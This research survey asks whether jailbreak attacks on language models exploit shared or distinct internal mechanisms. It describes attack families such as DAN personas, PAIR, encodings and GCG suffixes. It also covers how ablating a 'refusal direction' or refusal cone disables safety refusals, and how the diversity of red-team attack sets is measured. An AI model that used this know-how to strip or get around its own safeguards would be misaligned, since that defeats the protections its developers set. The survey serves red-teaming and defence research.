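# Do Differently Worded Attacks on Language Models Exploit Different Internal Failures?

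## What would it mean for differently worded attacks to exploit the same weakness?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else uses them. When the system is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, the red team mostly writes prompts or has another model write them. It keeps the adversarial prompts, which are the ones that make the model do what its safety training was meant to prevent. Developers then test new models on these prompts and train models to resist them.

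Both uses call for varied attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, a paper on OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, argue that the usual attack collections are too small, so a model overfits to their attack patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They also want an automated attacker to produce many styles of attack, even for a single goal. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow what a model produces, so training the attacker can reduce this variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

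Suppose a red team has 1,000 prompts that all work against one model, including stories, ciphers and arguments. The set would look varied to a reader and score as diverse on the usual measures, which compare prompts by their wording or meaning. The team still does not know whether it has found many weaknesses or the same one 1,000 times. If it is one weakness, a single fix might stop every prompt from working, and the team may have missed all the model's other weaknesses.

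To find out, the team has to look at what each prompt does inside the model. A prompt's failure mechanism is the chain of internal changes by which it turns a refusal into compliance. Text diversity is how much the prompts in a set differ in wording or meaning, and internal diversity is how many different failure mechanisms the set triggers in a given model. Whether text diversity is a good guide to internal diversity is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as the same mechanism.

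### Refusals, jailbreaks and success rates

A chat model first learns to predict text from an enormous and varied body of writing (pretraining). Its developers then train it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse certain kinds of request. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt, or a type of one, that gets an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks fall into attack families, each built on one technique:

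- Persona framing and role-play give the model a character or a fictional scene and ask for the answer from inside it. DAN, a persona prompt that spread on social media in the early months of ChatGPT, is the best-known case.
- Rewriting attacks use a second language model to rephrase the request repeatedly until the target answers. PAIR is a much-studied example.
- Persuasion attacks present the request with a rhetorical strategy that a person designed.
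- Encoding attacks put the request into a cipher, program code or a language that safety training covered thinly.
- Optimised suffixes are strings of text, often gibberish, that a search algorithm finds and adds to the request. The standard algorithm, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), needs access to the model's internals.
- Multi-turn attacks approach the request over several messages.

The boundaries between types of attack are loose. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), sorts the published methods into seven types and places any method that fits several under its dominant technique. All such groupings describe how an attacker makes a prompt, but not what the prompt does once the model processes it.

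The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge, usually another language model, marks as having produced the harmful answer. A model can stop refusing and still give no harmful answer. For example, it may misunderstand an encoded request and reply about something else. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) therefore labels outcomes as refusal, compliance or unclear.

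It is also impossible to tell from a success rate alone why an attack worked. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 37% for PAIR and 39% for a persuasion attack called PAP. These rates are equally consistent with the two attacks exploiting the same weakness or unrelated ones. Xu and colleagues warn that attacks with similar rates may need very different defences, yet 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys they compared judged attacks by success rate alone.

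### Two explanations from training

Wei and colleagues gave the best-known account of why jailbreaks work, proposing two ways safety training fails. Their account predates most of the research on model internals.

They called one of them competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, an attack may dictate how the reply has to open. The instruction looks harmless, so the model's instruction training favours obeying it, and after such an opening a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation. When the researchers replaced the opening with a neutral greeting, the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

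Mismatched generalization, their other failure mode, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, which leaves a model with abilities that its safety training never addressed. For example, a large model can learn a text encoding during pretraining and follow instructions written in it, although its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that encoding. The model then responds to such a request as it would to any other instruction.

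Wei and colleagues tested the idea by using it to design attacks, which they tried on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' red teaming and 317 more that they had set aside until the attacks were ready. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 in the smaller set. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reported support for mismatched generalization, based on compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually.

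This is good evidence that the two principles help an attacker, but weaker evidence about mechanism, since Wei and colleagues worked through a chat interface and saw only the replies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for failure were not well enough understood. We also can't infer from the two categories how many failure mechanisms exist. An encoded request and a persona prompt might succeed for different reasons rooted in training and still disturb the same internal signal. Two persona prompts might also disturb different signals.

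### Activations, positions and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token is represented by an activation, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard description of how these vectors develop. Each token starts with a vector called its embedding. Every layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output back, so the vector at any depth, known as the residual stream, is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Layers add to it through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately.

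The residual stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. These numbers need not mean anything individually. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space that correspond to concepts. The working hypothesis is that many concepts have such a direction, and that a concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along it.

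Token position also matters. Chat software wraps a user's message in a template that puts a few fixed tokens after the whole request and directly before the reply, which makes those tokens a natural place to look for a decision to refuse.

The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations of each set at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts:

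r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this with 128 requests of each kind in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They computed a candidate direction for every layer and every template token after the request, then kept the one that worked best on separate requests. Removing this "refusal direction" suppresses refusal, and adding it causes refusal.

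What such a vector represents depends on the comparison used to compute it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, took the difference in activations between the same harmful and harmless prompts at two positions. The template tokens after the request gave the refusal direction, and the last token of the request gave a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model registers the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduced this distinction and offers causal evidence for it. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model judges the instructions harmful.

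In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) averaged a model's activations on requests with a given type of jailbreak and subtracted the average for the same requests without it. The result, called a jailbreak vector, is the average change that type of jailbreak makes to the model's activations.

### Editing activations, with a worked example

A direction found by subtraction might only accompany refusal. To test whether it has any influence, researchers edit activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to an activation x:

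x′ = x + a·r

A positive a pushes towards refusal and a negative one away from it. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. If r has length 1, the formula is:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

Here x·r is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It measures how far x extends along r.

As a made-up example with three-number activations, suppose the mean activation is (4, 5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the length-1 vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For the activation x = (2, 1, 3), the extent along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Ablation therefore subtracts 2r, or (1.2, 1.6, 0), and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). The new extent along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the third number is unchanged because r is zero there. Steering the original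 x with a = 5 would instead give (5, 5, 3) and raise its extent along r from 2 to 7.

If a model stops refusing harmful requests after ablation, refusal depended on the ablated direction. Adding the vector tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, which it is if the model starts refusing harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in 13 open models. They ablated the direction at every layer and token position but added the vector at only one layer. Circuit studies make finer edits to find the components that carry an effect, for instance by replacing one attention head's output with its output on another prompt.

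### Comparing what two attacks do

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). If one attack moves the harmful request from the earlier example at (4, 5, 2) to (1, 1, 2), and another moves it to (1, 1, 8), both cut its extent along r from 6.4 to 1.4, so the refusal signal falls by the same amount. But the changes are (−3, −4, 0) and (−3, −4, 6), and their cosine similarity is only about 0.64, because the second attack also raised the third coordinate by 6, which may or may not have mattered.

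Geometry alone can't show whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Ball and colleagues therefore separate geometric similarity, which is the cosine between two jailbreak vectors, from effect similarity, which is whether subtracting one jailbreak's vector stops another jailbreak from working. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that their directions differed, but steering along them had much the same effect. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed that two directions at right angles can still interact, because editing one may change the other in later layers. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that two attacks use separate mechanisms.

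Researchers also often use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to predict some property, here usually whether a jailbreak will succeed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and converts it into a probability. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes and small neural networks on 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods. If a probe trained on some attacks fails on another, that suggests the new attack produces a different pattern in the activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activation but not that the model uses it, so Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the model.

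A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. People can interpret many of these features by looking at the texts that trigger them. A sparse autoencoder can show that a single refusal direction is a mixture of features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports one such case, in which all the kinds of refusal share a core of features and each kind also has features of its own.

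### Three senses of "the same mechanism"

With these tools the claim that two attacks exploit the same weakness can mean at least three things.

It can mean that the attacks cause the same change in the model's activations, for example that both weaken the refusal direction just before the reply begins. It could also mean only that both stop the model from refusing, but every successful jailbreak does that by definition, so learning this doesn't help a red team. Whether two attacks change activations in the same way can depend on the layer examined. Xu and colleagues found that successful prompts formed a separate cluster for each attack method in a model's early layers, but that in a deep layer all the jailbreaks lay in one region, well apart from benign prompts. The attacks may have converged by that layer, but some of the gap could also arise because jailbreaks share harmful subject matter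 that benign prompts lack.

Alternatively, two attacks might share an earlier step that leads to the loss of refusal, most obviously a failure to recognise the harm in the request. Role-play attacks do not seem to work this way. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared harmful requests with closely matched benign ones and found that the internal difference between them stayed strong at the request, then weakened where the answer starts. Chua and colleagues saw a similar pattern for DAN, which lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Two other kinds of attack also succeeded, but successful PAIR prompts lowered the harmfulness signal instead, and an attack that hides the request in program code lowered both.

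Or the attacks might share the feature of the prompt that causes the change, such as a persona, a fictional frame or an unfamiliar encoding. Finding that feature takes controlled comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues divided role-play prompts into persona, scenario and closing instructions and tested all eight combinations. A part with little effect by itself could have a large one when the others were present, so the cause is sometimes a combination of parts. Kirch and colleagues also conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct prompt features, but by "features" they mean patterns in the activations at the last token of the prompt, which may not match anything a reader would notice in the text.

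Two attacks can produce the same final change through different prompt features. A persona prompt and a request in cipher look almost nothing alike, yet both may leave the refusal direction equally weak. This is why some findings that seem contradictory are compatible. Ball and colleagues asked whether one vector could undo many attacks, and concluded that different jailbreaks may work through a similar internal mechanism. Kirch and colleagues asked whether one classifier could predict many attacks, and concluded that jailbreaks rely on different mechanisms.

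Which sense matters to a red team depends on the repair it plans. A defence that directly restores the refusal signal works against all the attacks only if they share a final change. A monitor that tracks the harmfulness signal will catch only the attacks that leave it intact, so the intermediate change matters there. Training on example prompts risks the overfitting that Wallace and colleagues describe, so the range of prompt features matters most for that repair. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, all weaken the refusal direction, 700 leave the harmfulness signal in place, 300 suppress it, and 40 distinct prompt features produce these changes. The team has found one weakness if it counts final changes, two if it counts intermediate changes, and 40 if it counts prompt features.

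## How is the diversity of an attack set measured from its text?

Red teams usually measure how much their prompts differ as text, and rarely count the failure mechanisms those prompts exploit. Prompts can differ in topic (what they ask for), wording (how they phrase the same request), or technique (the trick they use to get an answer). Common measures combine these differences in different proportions, so a set can look varied on one measure and repetitive on another.

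### Word overlap

Researchers have wanted diverse attacks since the start of automated red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. They wanted diverse questions "to catch diverse failure modes and maximize test coverage". By failure modes they meant kinds of bad behaviour, such as insults or discriminatory jokes, rather than anything inside the model.

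Prompting the attacker produced 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. Using reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for offensive replies raised the rate to over 40%. But 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible was an effective way to draw offensive replies.

Perez and colleagues measured this kind of repetition with Self-BLEU. BLEU began as a score for machine translation, and it measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the prompt set as the references. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the formula for a set V:

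Self-BLEU(V) = average over prompts t in V of BLEU(t, V without t)

Many researchers report 1 − Self-BLEU, so that a higher score means more diversity. Each prompt in a larger set has more prompts to overlap with, so researchers usually compare sets of different sizes by drawing random subsets of equal size and averaging their scores.

Take three harmless prompts:

- A: How do I bake bread at home?
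- B: What is the best way to make a loaf in my kitchen?
- C: How do I mend socks at home?

If we count only single words, A and C have seven words each and share five of them, while B shares no words with either. Self-BLEU is (5/7 + 0 + 5/7) / 3 = 0.476, and the diversity is 0.524. Because the measure depends only on word overlap, A and C count as similar although they are about different things, and A and B count as unrelated although they ask the same question.

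### Distance between embeddings

The obvious remedy is to compare meanings. A sentence-embedding model is a separate network that turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the vectors of the prompts, the usual score is:

embedding diversity = 1 − average over all pairs of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Suppose the similarities are 0.9 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C. Their mean is 1.4 / 3 = 0.467, so the diversity is 0.533. This is almost the same as the word-overlap score, but here C differs most from the other two, whereas by word overlap B did.

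An average over pairs can also hide a lot of duplication. If a set contains 50 copies of one prompt and 50 copies of an unrelated one, with a similarity of 0 between the two, its mean pairwise diversity is 0.505. That is nearly as high as the score for A, B and C. Measuring each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbour exposes the copies:

nearest-neighbour distance = average over i of the smallest 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), with j ≠ i

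This is 0 for the set of copies. For A, B and C it is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.3, which reflects that two of the three prompts are near-duplicates.

Many attack methods start from a list of plain harmful requests, called seeds, and rewrite them. For these, researchers sometimes measure how far each prompt has moved from its own seed sᵢ:

seed distance = average over i of 1 − cos(hᵢ, sᵢ)

This rewards heavy rewriting, even if the method rewrites every seed in the same way.

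Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, turned two of these measures into rewards. They argued that training an attacker only to succeed gives it no incentive to find new prompts once a few work. So they added bonuses for low word overlap and low embedding similarity to all its earlier prompts, which meant that a prompt's reward fell each time the attacker repeated it. They also added a small bonus for randomness. Against several small models, their attacker drew toxic replies at least about as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more diverse on both measures.

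They also compared it with an attacker rewarded for getting varied *replies*, which kept writing very similar prompts because the same question can get many different answers.

### Grids of topic and technique

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) instead fixes the kinds of variety in advance. It keeps prompts in a grid, with risk categories such as criminal planning along one side and attack styles such as role play along the other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the search, in which the program picks a stored prompt and a cell to fill, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. A judge compares the target model's answer to the new prompt with its answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the more effective prompt in the cell. This is a version of MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the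 best one overall.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a grid:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

QD-Score = sum over filled cells of the highest harm score in the cell

Coverage rewards filling new cells, and the QD-Score (quality-diversity score) also rewards prompts that work well. Neither counts a second prompt in the same cell, however different it is. The original method stored only one prompt per cell, but *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that meets its standard.

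The table shows how three changes to prompt A would affect each measure. The embedding similarities are invented, but the word counts are real.

| Change to "How do I bake bread at home?" | New prompt | Words also in the original | Embedding similarity to the original | Grid cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | What is the best way to make a loaf in my kitchen? | 0 of 12 | 0.9 | Same |
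| New topic | How do I mend socks at home? | 5 of 7 | 0.3 | New topic, same technique |
| New technique | You are a baker in a play. How do I bake bread at home? | 7 of 14 | 0.7 | Same topic, new technique |

The paraphrase increases word diversity the most but does not increase coverage. The new topic increases embedding diversity the most. The new technique ranks between the paraphrase and the new topic on both word and embedding diversity. It increases coverage on the grid as much as the new topic does, but only because someone included role play in the list of techniques.

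### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argued that prompts can be far apart in wording or embedding without being different attacks. They instead measured diversity by the kinds of harm the attacks elicit and the methods they use, sorting attacks into a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. A safety classifier assigns the category from the prompt and the reply together, and a language model assigns the style from the prompt.

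They trained four attackers, each responsible for some of the styles. For each attempt, they asked for a category and a style, and the reward was the product of that category's probability, that style's probability and the reply's harm score. Coverage reached 96% on Llama-3.1-8B and 98% on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. GFlowNets, an earlier training method that also aims for varied prompts, reached 74% to 80%, and Rainbow Teaming reached 40% to 66%.

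Coverage slightly overstates this result, because a cell counts as filled even if its best prompt works poorly. On Llama, the method's QD-Score was 102.2 out of a possible 154, which means an average harm score of about 0.69 in the filled cells. GFlowNets scored 80.2. Wang and colleagues also trained their attackers on the labels they later used to score them, an advantage the rival training methods didn't have. When they had a different model relabel the styles as a check, their QD-Score on Llama fell to 96.2 and the GFlowNets score fell to 71.7, so the lead wasn't an artifact of the original labels. The new judge still used the same 11 styles, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another list could change the scores.

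Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, added personas to RainbowPlus. The model that rewrites the prompts does so from the point of view of an invented person, either an expert attacker or an everyday user. Some personas were fixed, and a language model generated others to suit each prompt. Besides word diversity, they used a measure called Distance-Nearest, which despite its name isn't the nearest-neighbour distance above. It starts from the embedding hᵢ of each successful prompt and subtracts the embedding uᵢ of the closest failed prompt:

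dᵢ = hᵢ − uᵢ

Distance-Nearest = average over all pairs of the distance between dᵢ and dⱼ

A set scores high if the differences between success and failure point in many directions. These are the averages over six target models, from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families:

| Method | Attack success rate | Word diversity | Distance-Nearest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 | 0.923 |
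| With a political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 | 0.858 |
| With a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 | 0.937 |
| With generated expert personas | 22.3% | 0.632 | 0.935 |
| With generated everyday users | 16.0% | 0.670 | 0.980 |

The fixed experts raised success but lowered word diversity, as one would expect when a single character shapes every prompt. Generated personas raised both. The gains in success are smaller than they first appeared. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, tested only GPT-4o and reported gains of up to 144.1%, while the largest average gain over six models was 68%. On GPT-4o, the historical revisionist persona lowered word diversity from 0.61 to 0.51 but slightly raised the other diversity measure, Distance-Nearest, from 0.92 to 0.96.

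In *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025), the attacker uses no seeds. It receives a short description of a person, such as an engineer who maintains satellites, and writes an indirect question that person might ask. A second model predicts how many of six small target models the question would succeed against, and the attacker revises questions with low predicted scores. The 820 prompts with the highest predicted scores succeeded 81.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 43.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

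Diao and colleagues measured embedding diversity in two ways for seven attack sets, of which four are shown here.

| Attack set | Distance from seeds | Diversity within the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeChameleon (requests hidden in code) | 0.745 | 0.291 |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 0.776 | 0.470 |
| GPTFuzzer (mutated templates) | 0.908 | 0.652 |
| AutoRed, top-scoring prompts | 0.925 | 0.828 |

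The embeddings of CodeChameleon's prompts are far from those of the plain seed requests but very close to each other. Its template takes up so much of each prompt that the embeddings mostly reflect the template. Applying one technique to every request can therefore move the embeddings a long way and still make the set look uniform. Reporting only the distance from the seeds would not show that uniformity.

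The last of these studies has the least encouraging results for reinforcement learning. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, by Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), describes an attacker meant to pursue any goal stated in plain language, including goals missing from its training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 36,220 instructions, each combining a goal, a specific example of it and a suggested way to disguise the request. Another model judged success. On the training goals, the best version succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for Qwen3-8B without this training. On new goals, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% without the training.

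The diversity score uses mean cosine similarity among the successful attacks for each goal separately, so the variety of goals doesn't inflate it. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. Among the trained models, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks. Greater success therefore doesn't always mean less diversity, at least when the instructions supply varied examples and disguises.

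Padmakumar and colleagues then rewarded diversity directly, by penalising similarity to a set of the untrained model's attacks. In one setup this improved diversity and success on new goals, though results on the training goals were slightly worse. In the setup that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed. Each result comes from a single run, so it's hard to tell how reliable either is. Despite the better scores, the team could not identify any new features from the diversity reward when they read the attacks.

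### Why a high score leaves the mechanism open

None of these calculations uses the target model's activations. Self-BLEU compares strings of words, and embeddings come from a different network. PersonaTeaming, AutoRed and the NVIDIA study all used the same small one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Grid labels come from a judge. The only data taken from the target are its replies, which determine whether an attack counts as successful and, in Wang and colleagues' grid, which harm it produced. Distance-Nearest comes closest to addressing why an attack worked, since it compares successes with failures, but it still measures the difference between two texts.

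A fixed set of 1,000 prompts therefore has the same Self-BLEU and embedding diversity whichever model it targets, but its internal diversity can differ between models because they may process the same prompts differently.

Text diversity could overstate the number of mechanisms that an attack set exploits. Hong and colleagues noticed that some of their attacker's varied prompts against Dolly, an early open model, were unfinished sentences. Dolly tended to continue a text instead of following it as an instruction, so prompts on many topics could exploit that one tendency. AutoRed's prompts range from healthcare to construction, which improves their embedding score, but nearly all of them rely on a persona and an indirect question. Some are also quite mild, such as a published example that asks for home remedies for a dog's infection, which a model may not have refused anyway.

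Grids have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects are three separate styles in Wang and colleagues' grid and account for 42 of its 154 cells. All three might work because safety training included little unusual spelling or vocabulary, which is the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described. If so, more than a quarter of the grid could represent one weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* even justifies searching a grid partly by assuming some overlap between cells, since a prompt that works for one risk category may need only small changes to work for another.

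The scores could also be too low. Role play is one style in the grid, but one persona prompt might weaken the refusal signal while another keeps the model from representing the request as harmful. Both prompts would fall in the same cell if they involved the same kind of harm, so the second would add nothing to coverage.

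## Does a model refuse by a single internal direction?

If every refusal depends on one signal inside the model, any successful attack must weaken that signal or block its effect, however the prompt is worded. If refusal depends on several signals, different prompts could disable different ones, so a varied set of attacks would be more likely to exploit several weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that edit activations directly, so it shows more about what can switch refusal off than about what jailbreak prompts do.

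### The case for one direction

Arditi and colleagues made the original case for a single refusal direction. They studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, and others through ordinary fine-tuning. The result therefore doesn't depend on one developer or training method.

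In the ablation test, Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unedited models refused nearly all the requests, while the edited ones refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a safety classifier to check the replies for harmful content. They then added the direction while the models handled 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

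An edit that badly damaged a model might also stop it from refusing, so the researchers tested the edited models' other abilities. On tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, the largest edited model in each family scored within 1.5 points of the original. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

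Llama 2 is a partial exception, because with its default system prompt it still withheld most harmful answers after losing the direction. Arditi and colleagues tested a permanent version of the edit on HarmBench, another benchmark, using each model's default system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The system prompt made much less difference to the Qwen models. Llama 2's prompt includes explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that the prompt's content wasn't the whole explanation.

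Arditi and colleagues also tested how an attack changes the model's activations along the refusal direction. They took one adversarial suffix that worked against Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran the model on 128 harmful requests, each presented alone, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the plain requests and those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to roughly the level of harmless requests.

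Arditi and colleagues then picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request itself. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention to its own tokens, and their output along the refusal direction fell sharply. Plausibly, the suffix draws attention away from the harmful words, the refusal signal fails to build up, and the model answers. But the analysis covers one suffix in one small model, so it can't show that other suffixes work this way, let alone attacks that use stories or ciphers. They add that they don't know what the direction represents, and that it might track harm or danger.

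These experiments show that changing one direction is usually enough to switch refusal on or off, but they don't rule out other ways of doing it.

### Other directions that also work

The difference in means can't reveal alternatives, because it gives only one vector for each layer and token position. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions by gradient descent, a method that starts with a random vector and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce a score called the loss. Their loss has three parts:

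loss = a × L(ablate) + b × L(add) + c × L(retain)

L(ablate) is low if ablating the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and L(add) is low if adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. L(retain) is low if ablation leaves the replies to harmless requests unchanged. The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means and had smaller side effects. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA before any edit, 47.8 after Wollschläger and colleagues ablated the difference in means, and 51.4 after they ablated the new direction.

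The same search can look for a whole region of directions that work. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised sets of vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, all at right angles to each other, and considered the cone between them:

cone = all vectors w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ, with no w below 0 and at least one above 0

If b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the cone contains every mixture of the two with no negative weights, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). In a refusal cone, each of these mixtures should control refusal by itself.

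They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models. The larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because they represent each token with more numbers (5,120 in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

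Ablating any one direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone should be enough to stop a model from refusing, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove all five dimensions. This is compatible with a single control that all the directions disturb. But there is some evidence that the directions do different things. On Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues ablated several directions from the cone separately and kept the best result for each prompt. This worked better than sampling the same number of replies with one direction ablated, as long as the number of attempts was small.

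### Directions that leave each other alone

Directions at right angles are not necessarily separate controls, because ablating one can change what later layers write along the other.

Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second. The normal result is (2, 2). If we ablate the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1), and the layer adds nothing. The second number is then 1 instead of 2, even though the two directions are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in practice with the difference in means and a refusal direction at right angles to it. Ablating either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

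They therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions r and v pass it if, at every layer considered:

cos(x, r) = cos(x after ablating v, r)

cos(x, v) = cos(x after ablating r, v)

Here x is the activation at that layer, so any effect that builds up through earlier layers makes the two directions less independent. To find independent directions, they added a penalty to the loss for any change in these cosines at the last token of harmful requests. They then searched for one direction at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference in means and all earlier directions.

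Several directions met these conditions closely enough to suppress refusal much better than random vectors, though later ones tended to work less well. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated them together in Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each added direction. With four directions, it passed the rate for the difference in means, and after that the gains shrank. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no improvement, which suggests that the independent directions affect different aspects of refusal. Adversarial text can also suppress a second, independent direction, so doing this does not require editing activations.

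This is the best evidence against a single mechanism, but it has limits. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by editing the model along the difference in means. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their test also compares only the directions themselves. Two directions could have no effect on each other and still feed into the same later signal, which would then be the common control.

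### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. If the same internal mechanism controls both these refusals and safety refusals, it is probably quite general. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Their prompts included hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. One set was benign prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake.

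They computed a direction for each kind, using a difference in means. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were very close, with a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and mistaken refusals were almost at right angles, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95.

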